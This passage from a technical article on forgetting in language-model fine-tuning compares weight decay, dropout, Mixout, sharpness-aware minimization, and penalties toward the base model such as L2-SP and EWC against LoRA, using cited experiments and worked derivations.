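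Biderman and colleagues also used a small weight decay, 10⁻⁶, in the main StarCoder-Python runs, for both LoRA and full finetuning. In full finetuning, over 20 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps, this would shrink a weight by about 2% if gradient updates didn't counteract it. The decay doesn't affect LoRA's frozen base weights. This difference is probably too small to explain much of the gap between the two methods on that dataset.

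### Fast changes in behavior and slow changes inside the model

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two penalties directly on much smaller models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a model that stops doing something has also lost the representations it used to do it, meaning the internal patterns of activation that stand for features of the text. To track behavior and representations separately, they needed data whose hidden structure they knew completely.

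The experiments used an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. A sequence starts as a single symbol, and each round replaces every symbol with a pair, so four rounds produce 16 symbols. In the main experiment, there were 24 possible symbols at each level, and each could expand into any of 6 pairs. These pairs work like synonyms, since they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every valid sequence can be traced back to its hidden structure in exactly one way. This grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

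The team pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol. They then deleted half of each symbol's expansions from the grammar and finetuned the model on sequences from the reduced grammar, which contained nothing new to learn.

Luo and colleagues measured behavior by counting how often the model used a deleted rule when generating sequences. To measure representations, they took a sequence from the reduced grammar, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activations before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two pairs as equivalent. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier to read a hidden symbol from the activations, using only sequences with kept rules, and tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule had expanded that symbol.

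The model soon stopped using the deleted rules, as their share of the generated output fell from one half to almost zero at every level of the grammar. But the representations remained intact for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the model could still use it to predict what followed almost as well as possible. The representations of deleted and kept synonyms drifted apart only with much longer finetuning, and the model's ability to use deleted rules then declined too.

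Behavior changed in a regular order, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The time needed at level ℓ grew roughly as

t ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of expansions kept for each symbol. With k = 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. During pretraining, each additional level above the second had needed about 6 times as much data. Luo and colleagues think finetuning was faster because the model could reuse features that pretraining had already built. They derive the formula from the size of the first gradient step in a simplified linear model, but acknowledge that the argument is only justified for the lowest level. Why it also works higher up is still unexplained.

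### What the learning rate reveals about the slow phase

The team suspected that the slow loss of representations came from random noise in training. Each step uses a small random batch of data, so the weights keep jittering even when the model has nothing left to learn. If nothing in the new data protects the representations of deleted rules, this jitter will eventually scramble them.

This hypothesis makes a testable prediction. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all point the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to travel a distance D is therefore

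t ≈ D/η for steady movement, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random movement

If D is 100 times the length of a single step, steady movement covers it in 100 steps, but random movement takes about 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these figures to 200 and 40,000.

Luo and colleagues finetuned the model at three learning rates η, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. As predicted, the time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose the representations scaled as 1/η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from θ₀ also grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

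Another possible explanation was that the loss kept pushing down the probability of the deleted rules even after the model had almost stopped using them, and that this continued pressure damaged the representations. To test this, the team changed the loss to ignore any symbol that was already very improbable. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the representations deteriorated as fast as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

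The scaling laws suggest that a lower learning rate reduces random movement for the same amount of learning. If a developer lowers the rate by a factor of ten and trains ten times as long, the steady movement, ηt, stays the same, so the model should learn about as much. The random movement, η√t, falls to about a third. This calculation assumes that the noise does not change with the learning rate, and Luo and colleagues did not test the prediction on benchmark scores.

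### Both penalties in the same experiment

Luo and colleagues then repeated the finetuning with either weight decay or a pull toward θ₀. They tried several values of λ for each and applied both penalties separately from Adam's step, as AdamW does. Only the target of the pull differed, so this is almost exactly the comparison in the two-weight example.

Weight decay made the model lose the representations sooner. The classifier's accuracy on deleted rules fell after about 1/(ηλ) steps, so it fell earlier when λ was larger. When λ was so small that 1/(ηλ) exceeded the number of steps noise alone would take to erase the representations, weight decay made little difference.

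The pull toward θ₀ had the opposite effect. The weights eventually stopped moving away from the base model, at a shorter distance when λ was larger. With a strong enough pull, the classifier's accuracy stayed close to 100% for the entire run. The weakest pull only delayed the drop in accuracy.

A short calculation shows why the distance levels off. If a weight takes random steps of size η and each step also pulls it back by a fraction ηλ of its distance from θ₀, the two effects eventually balance at a typical distance of

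√(η / 2λ)

Quadrupling λ halves this distance. Weight decay limits the random movement in the same way, but around zero, so the weight still ends up far from its starting value.

In the fast phase, the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly with weight decay or the pull toward θ₀ as with no penalty. Suppressing the rules required only a small change in the weights, which the gradients could sustain against even the strongest pull. The pull preserved old representations without preventing the model from adapting, which is useful to the developer, but it won't protect old behavior that the new data discourages.

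This may help explain the 2024 results. Test scores measure behavior, and most of the forgetting under full finetuning happened within the first 4 epochs. The harm from weight decay came later, as one would expect from the grammar experiment. The parallel is imperfect because the reduced grammar directly taught the model to avoid the deleted rules, whereas nothing in Magicoder's programming exercises teaches a model to answer commonsense questions wrongly.

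The timescales don't quite match either. At λ = 10⁻⁴ under Composer's convention, the equivalent of 1/(ηλ) is 10,000 steps at full strength. The 16-epoch run amounted to 1,558 such steps, about 16% of that period, whereas weight decay destroyed the grammar models' representations only after roughly the full period. Either Llama's test scores are more sensitive to shrinkage than the classifier was, or something else contributed to the late deterioration.

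Under PyTorch's convention, weight decay is usually much weaker than this, and at typical settings it should have almost no effect on retention. It becomes a concern with long runs, high learning rates, or software that doesn't multiply the coefficient by the learning rate.

### Are the lost skills recoverable?

If the representations survive the fast phase, the model should be able to recover its old behavior quickly. Luo and colleagues tested this by training the finetuned models on the full grammar again. Models from the interval between the two phases relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Models from after the slow phase had lost most of this advantage, and relearned only the top-level rules faster than a new model did.

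The bottom level was an exception throughout. A new model learns the rules at that level in very few steps, while a finetuned model must first undo their suppression. Relearning also slowed well before the classifier detected any damage to the representations, apparently because the model had assigned the deleted rules lower and lower probability. The relearning results come from a single random seed, so the exact times may not be reliable.

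The same separation appeared in natural language. The team trained an 8-layer transformer on passages in English or French, then finetuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps. To test whether it could still represent French, the team compared its activations for real French sentences with those for the same words in random order. The two sets of activations became more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing its ability to represent French. When French text returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered French almost immediately, but recovery was much slower afterward. An English-Turkish model behaved similarly, although the two languages share little grammar.

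Evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues finetuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to prefer certain styles of code formatting, and found a similar separation only in some cases. Their main results also use finetuning data that is a narrower version of the pretraining data. When they finetuned on entirely new grammar rules, the model went through phases of forgetting and relearning that they have not yet analyzed in detail. They compared the two penalties in the grammar models, so the comparison shows clearly how each works, but not how much either would matter in a 7-billion-weight model trained for a few thousand steps.

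### Weight decay during pretraining

This is not a reason to avoid weight decay in pretraining, where its effects are different. The starting weights are random, so nothing is lost when their share of the moving average shrinks. The training data also covers the skills the base model will have, so the gradients maintain the weights those skills need.

A simple formula shows how this support works. Suppose the training loss has curvature h along some weight and is lowest at w*. With plain gradient descent and weight decay, the weight settles at

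w = h w* / (h + λ)

If h is much larger than λ, decay hardly moves the weight from its best value, but if h is zero, the weight goes to zero. In pretraining, a weight that matters for commonsense reasoning has a positive h, because the data includes text that requires such reasoning. When someone finetunes the model on code alone, h for the same weight may drop close to zero. Weight decay that was harmless in pretraining can then shrink the weight to near zero, even with the same coefficient.

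Weight decay also serves a different purpose in pretraining. A large language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to overfit, and decay is useful mainly because it makes training more stable and helps the model reach a lower loss. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* reports that the best averaging period, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. That rule is meant to achieve a low training loss, and there is no reason to expect the same setting to preserve old skills in finetuning.

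Weight decay in pretraining might still affect finetuning. Earlier studies cited by Luo and colleagues found that large weights can be one reason why a network loses its ability to learn new things. A base model with smaller weights may therefore be easier to finetune, but it may also forget more easily. Luo and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own base models, where those with larger weights kept their representations for longer during finetuning, perhaps because the same amount of noise is smaller relative to a large weight. These models had also trained for ten times as many steps and on larger grammars, so the difference may have nothing to do with weight size. To separate the effects, one would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with different amounts of decay, finetune them all without decay, and compare their learning-forgetting frontiers.

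## What dropout does to forgetting

Attention dropout made almost no difference to forgetting in the 2024 runs on Llama-2-7B. Earlier work on small networks had suggested that dropout would help. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) concluded in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that it is always best to train with dropout.

### Early results on small networks

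Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on an old task and then on a new one, using three pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks were to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different order for each task. In another, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another. The last pair combined Amazon reviews with digits, which have little in common.

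For each pair of tasks, they compared ordinary training with dropout in networks built from four kinds of unit, and tried 25 random settings for each of the eight combinations. They plotted the lowest error on the new task for each level of error on the old one. Dropout gave the best curve on all three pairs, so its advantage didn't come merely from learning less of the new task.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought network size might explain much of dropout's benefit. In a separate test on digits, the best network trained with dropout had 56% more weights than the best one trained without it, and a larger network may have room to learn a new task without overwriting the old one. But when the two tasks were dissimilar, dropout usually worked best with smaller networks and still improved the results. They concluded that dropout must have some other benefit that they could not yet explain.

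Network size can't help someone who finetunes a language model, because the base model's size is already fixed. The 2013 networks were also trained with dropout on both tasks, so the protection could have come from using dropout on the old task, which someone finetuning a downloaded model can't control.

### The average effect in a linear model

A linear model shows what dropout does on average. Suppose the model predicts y as a weighted sum of features, Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and training minimizes the squared error. Dropout replaces each xⱼ with mⱼxⱼ/(1 − p), which makes the prediction random. The average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Dropout leaves the mean unchanged, and each factor mⱼ/(1 − p) has variance p/(1 − p), so the average loss is

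(y − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The second term is a squared penalty on the weights. Like weight decay, it pulls them toward zero rather than toward the base model's weights, but it also depends on the data. If a feature is always zero in the new data, dropout does not shrink its weight. In the earlier two-weight example, w₂ would stay at 1 however long training lasted. This may be why the dropout runs on Llama-2-7B did not get worse at 8 and 16 epochs the way the weight decay runs did.

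The penalty is also smaller when the weight is spread over several features. Suppose two features both equal 1 throughout the new data, the target is 1, and the base model's weights are 1 and 0. The base model already fits the new data perfectly, so plain finetuning doesn't change it. With dropout at p = 0.1, the average loss is lowest when both weights are about 0.47. If the old data contains examples with only the first feature, the prediction for them falls from 1 to 0.47, which is forgetting caused by dropout alone. If 1 is also the right answer for old examples with only the second feature, the prediction for those improves from 0 to 0.47. Whether spreading the weight helps an old skill therefore depends on how the features occur in the old data, which finetuning doesn't use.

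### What attention dropout masks

In an attention layer, position i in the text computes Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the vector that position j offers and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. By the same calculation as before, masking the attention weights adds noise with a variance of

(p / (1 − p)) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ²‖vⱼ‖²

If all the vectors have the same length, a position that attends to a single other position gets ten times as much noise as one that divides its attention equally among ten. Training with this noise should therefore discourage a model from relying on one position.

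The linear result carries over only loosely. The attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all shrink toward zero, and the pressure is toward more even attention. They are also not trained weights themselves, since the model computes them afresh for each text. Later layers then transform the result in nonlinear ways. For small amounts of noise in a nonlinear network, dropout on activations hᵢ adds roughly

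½ (p / (1 − p)) Σᵢ hᵢ² ∂²L/∂hᵢ²

to the loss L. In the linear model, this reduces to the squared penalty above. In general, it penalizes solutions in which the loss curves sharply as the activations change. Attention dropout also adds no masks in the feedforward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B.

### Dropout inside LoRA

With LoRA, dropout does pull toward the base model. The masks affect only the added product AB, which is the change from W₀, so shrinking it to zero restores the base model. In *ALLoRA*, Huang and Balestriero (2024) work out the penalty for a linear model with masks on the r numbers that pass between the two thin matrices. In the notation used here, it is

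(p / (1 − p)) γ² Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²(bᵢ·x)²

where aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ the matching row of B. The standard software masks the input to the added matrices instead, which changes the formula but still penalizes only the added product.

Early in training, this penalty acts almost entirely on the thin matrix that begins at zero, which must grow before the model can change at all. In a small digit classifier, varying the dropout rate changed that matrix's final size by more than 500%, but the other matrix's by only about 30%. One would expect this to limit forgetting, at least at high dropout rates.

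However, Huang and Balestriero argue that finetuning is too short for dropout to work as intended. The formula averages over all possible masks, but a real run draws new random masks at each step. The average of N such losses differs from the true average by at most σ/√N in expectation, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across draws. After 100 steps, the expected error can still be as large as σ/10, and guaranteeing an expected error of at most σ/100 takes 10,000 steps.

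To see how much this noise hurts, they pretrained a digit classifier on 4,096 images and adapted it with LoRA on 512 others, using either random masks or the exact average loss. The gap in test loss between the two methods grew with the dropout rate. It peaked after a few hundred steps and then slowly narrowed.

They also finetuned Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, to predict people's jobs from short descriptions. The table shows its accuracy on this new task, in percent, averaged over three runs.

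| Dropout rate | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs | Best | Epoch of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.92 | 78.00 | 79.81 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 77.96 | 79.95 | 80.27 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 77.68 | 80.50 | 80.54 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 77.44 | 80.77 | 80.78 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 77.22 | 80.65 | 80.65 | 10 |

In Huang and Balestriero's experiments, dropout either had no effect or slightly lowered scores after 3 epochs. By 10 epochs, the model without dropout had overfitted, and dropout raised scores by 2 to 3 points. Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, but they did not test whether the models kept their old abilities.

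Their argument might explain why dropout did so little in the shorter Llama runs, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The average pull is present in every step, while the noise from successive steps partly cancels, so the pull should grow relative to the noise as a run gets longer. But dropout gave no visible protection even in the longest Llama run, which had 3,088 steps.

### Swapping in the base model's weights instead of zero

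Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero for one training step. In *Mixout*, Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) proposed setting them to the base model's values instead. At each step, the network uses

θ₀ with probability p, and θ₀ + (θ − θ₀)/(1 − p) otherwise

Mixout is therefore dropout applied to the change Δθ. If the loss curves upward by at least m in every direction, the average loss under Mixout is at least

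L(θ) + (m/2) (p / (1 − p)) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

For ordinary dropout, zero replaces θ₀. Neural networks don't satisfy the curvature assumption, so this is only a guide to their behavior.

Lee and colleagues tested it by pretraining a small network on one collection of handwritten digits (EMNIST Digits) and finetuning it on another (MNIST), with ten runs per setting. As p rose, Mixout kept the weights closer to the base model, while dropout let them move farther away. The base network scored 99.2% on the old digits. After finetuning with Mixout, it scored about 72%, whatever the value of p. With dropout, it lost a further 4.1 points at p = 0.1, 7.4 at 0.2 and 10.5 at 0.3. (The paper's wording could also mean that these were dropout's total losses, but then dropout would have forgotten less than Mixout, and the paper reports the opposite.)

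Dropout toward zero caused more forgetting than dropout toward θ₀, so the center matters. But Mixout doesn't seem to have protected the old skill. At p = 0, both methods are plain finetuning, so if Mixout's score stays near 72% all the way down to that point, Mixout only avoided the extra harm that dropout caused. Mixout also brought the weights closer to the base model without improving retention, so distance alone doesn't determine forgetting. Luo and colleagues saw a clear benefit from an explicit pull toward θ₀ in their grammar models, but their runs were much longer.

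The main experiments in *Mixout* measured how reliably a model learns. Lee and colleagues finetuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, 20 times on each of four small datasets. They compared the usual dropout of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01 with several Mixout settings, including p = 0.8 and no weight decay.

| Dataset | Usual recipe, average | Usual recipe, best run | Mixout, average | Mixout, best run |
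|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| MRPC | 83.4 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| CoLA | 38.8 | 63.3 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| STS-B | 82.4 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 90.3 |

Mixout raised the average scores a lot, mostly because fewer runs failed to learn anything, but the best runs hardly changed. On CoLA, seven of the 20 runs with the usual recipe failed, compared with one for Mixout at p = 0.7. On a larger dataset, where training was already stable, a version of Mixout with a pull toward θ₀ scored 93.5 and the usual recipe scored 93.4. None of these scores measure forgetting.

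### Flat minima

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that dropout helps by favoring flat solutions, as the nonlinear formula above suggests. Later training should disturb these solutions less. They also cite a large study of image classifiers in which dropout consistently helped models learn tasks in sequence, while weight decay increased forgetting.

One study trained small networks on two scrambled-digit tasks in turn to find out which stage of training matters. The "stable" recipe combined dropout of 0.25 with a falling learning rate and batches of 16 examples. The "plastic" recipe used no dropout, a constant learning rate and batches of 256.

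| First task | Second task | Forgetting | Highest curvature after first task | Distance moved on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 | 2.2 | 73 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 | 2.2 | 174 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 | 7.7 | 75 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 | 7.7 | 178 |

Using the stable recipe only on the first task reduced forgetting by 75%, and using it only on the second reduced it by 36%. The curvature formula predicts the first reduction quite well, since the highest curvature fell by 71%. It predicts the second poorly, since the squared distance fell by 82% but forgetting fell by only 36%. Perhaps the shorter path ran in steeper directions.

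Someone who finetunes a base model controls only the second stage, where the benefit was smaller. That benefit may not have come from dropout, because the stable recipe also lowered the learning rate before the second task, which directly reduces how far the weights move. In the *Mixout* experiment, where only the regularizer changed, dropout made the weights move farther.

The same problem affects a rival explanation. In *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020) argue that dropout makes a network use different units for different tasks, so a new task disturbs fewer of the units an old one needs. After five scrambled-digit tasks, a network with dropout still scored 88.2% on the first, compared with 60.6% for one without. Its units were also more selective, and largely the same units stayed active for the first task throughout.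 But only the dropout network was trained with a falling learning rate, which they say dramatically improved stability.

### Flatness has to come before finetuning

The 2026 experiments by Watts and colleagues give better evidence that flatness protects language models. They used Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), an optimizer that moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training toward flat regions but roughly doubles the computation per step.

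They found that most of the benefit comes from using SAM at the end of pretraining, so it can be reserved for that phase. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard optimizer. Before finetuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on a set of benchmarks compared with 43.2. When both models had learned the new data equally well, the SAM model had lost 31% less benchmark performance after finetuning on MetaMath, 22% less after finetuning on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less after finetuning on instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the models were finetuned on a collection of texts about music.

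Dropout during finetuning can't flatten the loss on the old data, because pretraining has already fixed H in the curvature formula, ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ. Dropout can still change Δθ, and might happen to steer it in a flatter direction, but the finetuning data contain no information about which directions are flat for the old loss. Dropout can flatten the loss on the new data, which should make the new skill more durable if someone trains the model again later.

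Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. In their main experiments, they pretrained language models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music texts or instructions until they stopped improving, and then finetuned them on a third kind of data, such as chemistry. They varied the learning rate of the last stage to compare how well the models could learn the new material while retaining what they had learned in the middle stage. Dropout during the middle stage improved this trade-off. Mixing some of the middle-stage data into pretraining also helped, and the benefits of the two methods added together.

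Few studies have tested whether using dropout during finetuning reduces forgetting. Besides the 2024 comparison, the main one is the 2025 search on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in which the finetuned models got worse even at the new task. Feng and colleagues give developers a reason to use dropout when they expect others to finetune their model further, but their experiment doesn't show that those later users can protect the model by turning on dropout themselves.

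## Penalties that pull toward the base model

Weight decay and ordinary dropout both pull weights toward zero, so they are weak baselines for comparison with LoRA. Full finetuning with a penalty on the distance from the base model's weights, θ₀, is a fairer baseline. A penalty of this kind preserved old representations in Luo and colleagues' small grammar models, and other researchers have tried it on language models with billions of weights.

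### The plain penalty

The simplest version adds the squared distance from the base model to the loss on the new data:

L_new(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine proposed the L2-SP penalty in 2018 for convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time. SP stands for "starting point". The penalty requires a copy of the base model's weights but no old data. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 GB.

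Suppose the new loss has curvature h along some weight and is lowest at w*, and the base model's value is w₀. With plain gradient descent, the weight settles at

w = (h w* + 2λw₀) / (h + 2λ)

With λ = 0.001, a weight with h = 1 moves 99.8% of the way to w*, while a weight with h = 0.0001 moves only about 5% of the way. The penalty therefore mostly cancels movement that would barely improve performance on the new task, including random drift.

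L2-SP's weakness is that it treats all weights alike, however much the old skills depend on them. In the earlier model with two weights, the old loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. If the new task only requires their sum to rise by 0.2, raising each weight by 0.1 gives the smallest squared distance from the base model. The old loss then rises by ½ × (100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.505. Almost all of that increase comes from the first weight, which didn't need to move.

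### Weighting the penalty by importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016, multiplies each weight's penalty by an estimate of its importance to the old tasks:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

If F is 100 for the first weight in the example and 1 for the second, the penalty is lowest when the first rises by 0.002 and the second by 0.198. The old loss then rises by only 0.020, about a twenty-fifth as much, and the model does just as well on the new task. EWC can't help in this way if the new task requires changing the first weight itself, so the model must either forget some of the old task or learn less of the new one.

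The formula simplifies the curvature approximation, ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ. EWC keeps only the diagonal of H, which holds each weight's own curvature, and replaces it with the estimate Fᵢ. At λ = 1, training minimizes the new loss plus an estimate of the rise in the old loss. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe the same approximation statistically, as a bell curve of plausible weights around the trained ones. The curve is narrower for weights where a change would raise the old loss more.

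The estimate Fᵢ is the diagonal of the Fisher information. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the base model on a sample of the old data, or of similar data if the old data are not available.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the answer. This gives one number per weight.
3. Square each number.
4. Average the squares for each weight over the sample.

In symbols,

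Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ₀) / ∂θᵢ)²]

One number per weight is small enough to store, unlike the full H.

Squared gradients can measure curvature even though the average gradient at the base model should be close to zero. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and p is currently 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 when the answer is "yes" and −0.9 when it is "no". If "yes" is right 90% of the time, the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature of the loss, p(1 − p). In general, the average squared gradient equals the average curvature if the answers follow the model's own probabilities.

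In practice, the estimate is rougher. Many implementations use the answers in the data instead of sampling answers from the model, which is correct only to the extent that the model's probabilities match the data. Keeping only the diagonal also ignores pairs of weights that do damage only when they change together. The estimate can also take a lot of computing time and storage. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, timed one version that used 20,000 samples of general text. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it took about 27 hours on a single data-center GPU, and the result filled 23 GB.

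### A direct comparison with LoRA

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, compared the plain penalty with LoRA at r = 64 on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They finetuned each model for two epochs on all 395,000 examples of MetaMathQA and measured learning on GSM8K. They measured retention with the average score on six commonsense and science benchmarks, and with separate scores on MMLU's exam questions and MBPP's Python problems.

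They also tested two other methods. Weight averaging takes the result of an ordinary full finetuning run and moves every weight back to the midpoint between its finetuned value and its value in the base model. (Other mixtures are possible, but they used only this one.) Their own method, FLOW, leaves the weights alone and changes how much each training example counts. Example i gets a weight of

exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

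where ℓᵢ is the base model's loss on that example and τ is the median of these losses. An example with almost no loss counts nearly in full, one with the median loss counts 37%, and one with twice the median loss counts 14%. Training then concentrates on examples that the base model already predicts well, which should reduce how far the weights need to move.

The table shows accuracy in percent.

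| Model | Method | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K (learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base model | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| | Full finetuning | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
| | Penalty toward θ₀ | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
| | LoRA | 55.7 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 60.4 |
| | Weight averaging | 57.3 | 50.1 | 25.6 | 53.3 |
| | FLOW | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base model | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
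| | Full finetuning | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| | Penalty toward θ₀ | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
| | LoRA | 53.1 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 63.8 |
| | Weight averaging | 54.5 | 53.3 | 34.6 | 57.0 |
| | FLOW | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

On both models, the penalty scored higher than LoRA on GSM8K, MMLU and the commonsense tests, and lower only on MBPP, by 1.0 and 0.4 points. MBPP has 500 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and those gaps could easily be due to chance. The penalty's lead on GSM8K, 2.4 points on Gemma and 3.0 on Llama, is about twice the standard error of a single score. However, each result comes from one training run, and LoRA uses much less memory.

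Sanyal and colleagues took the penalty's strength, λ = 10⁻³, from an earlier paper without tuning it, so a better value may well exist. The learning rate is a bigger concern. They chose each method's rate by its GSM8K score alone, and the penalty runs ended up with half the rate of plain full finetuning on both models (5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ on Gemma, and 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Llama). A lower rate usually reduces forgetting by itself, and they report no scores for the lower rate without the penalty. Full finetuning with both the penalty and the lower rate can therefore match LoRA, but it is unclear how much the penalty contributes. The same uncertainty applies to FLOW, which also used the halved rates.

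Their experiments on image classifiers separate the two factors better, because the penalty runs used the same learning rates as plain finetuning. ResNet-50 started with 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, its original training set. After finetuning on one of six smaller collections, it averaged 36.9% on ImageNet without the penalty and 44.8% with it, so the penalty helped but most of the forgetting remained. Average accuracy on the new images barely changed (91.8% without the penalty, 91.6% with it). Here the team did try three penalty strengths, and kept the one with the best accuracy on the new images, which was the largest. Since it lowered that accuracy by only 0.2 points compared with plain finetuning, a stronger penalty would probably have preserved more of the accuracy on ImageNet.

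### Why weight averaging works as well as it does

Weight averaging had some of the best retention scores in the table but learned the least. The curvature formula predicts roughly this pattern. Halving Δθ cuts ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ to a quarter, so three quarters of the forgetting should disappear. If the new loss is also roughly quadratic around the finetuned weights, moving halfway back to the base model should lose a quarter of the improvement on the new task.

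The accuracy scores come surprisingly close. Averaging kept 74% of Gemma's gain on GSM8K and 76% of Llama's. On MBPP, where full finetuning did the most damage, 24% of the original drop remained for Gemma and 17% for Llama. Accuracy and loss are different measures, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The same calculation suggests that a fixed midpoint understates how well the method can work. Moving the weights only a quarter of the way back should keep about 94% of the gain while removing 44% of the forgetting. Sanyal and colleagues fixed the mixture at one half because they assumed that the user has no old data for choosing it.

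### Weight decay on LoRA's matrices

In full finetuning, weight decay shrinks the whole matrix, W₀ + ΔW. With LoRA, it acts only on A and B, so it pulls toward the base model, as dropout inside LoRA does. One decay step changes the product to

(1 − ηλ)A · (1 − ηλ)B = (1 − ηλ)²AB ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)AB

The pull toward the base model is usually weak. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a coefficient of 0.1 under PyTorch's convention, weight decay shrinks AB by about 4% in a thousand steps if gradients don't counteract it.

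Equal coefficients therefore define different regularizers in the two methods, as Ma (2026) points out in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*. Ma finetuned image classifiers and a 7-billion-weight language model on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. In most of these models, test loss rose with LoRA's rank, peaked, and then fell again at higher ranks (the second descent of the title). To check whether weight decay affected the comparison with full finetuning, Ma ran both methods on one small classifier with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. LoRA's test loss was about 0.08 higher than full finetuning's at each coefficient, even though its rank was high enough to produce any change to the matrices. Since the gap was just as large without decay, the difference between the regularizers did not cause it. Ma measured loss on the new task and not forgetting, so the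 experiment does not show how well decay on A and B protects old skills.

A standard identity shows what this kind of decay favors. Any change to a matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The sum of the strengths is the nuclear norm, written ‖AB‖∗. For any A and B,

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖AB‖∗

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Among all pairs with the same product, the smallest value of the left side is exactly the nuclear norm.

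In the rank-one case, A is a single column a and B is a single row b, so their product has one nonzero singular value, ‖a‖‖b‖. The left side exceeds this value by ½(‖a‖ − ‖b‖)², which is zero when a and b have equal length. For higher ranks, the same argument applies to each column of A and the matching row of B. Equality holds when these pairs line up with the singular directions of the product and the two vectors in each pair have equal length.

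Suppose AB is the 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 5. If A and B are both diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the left side is ½(5 + 5) = 5. If A is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 and B is diagonal with entries 1 and 1, the product is the same, but the left side is ½(17 + 2) = 9.5.

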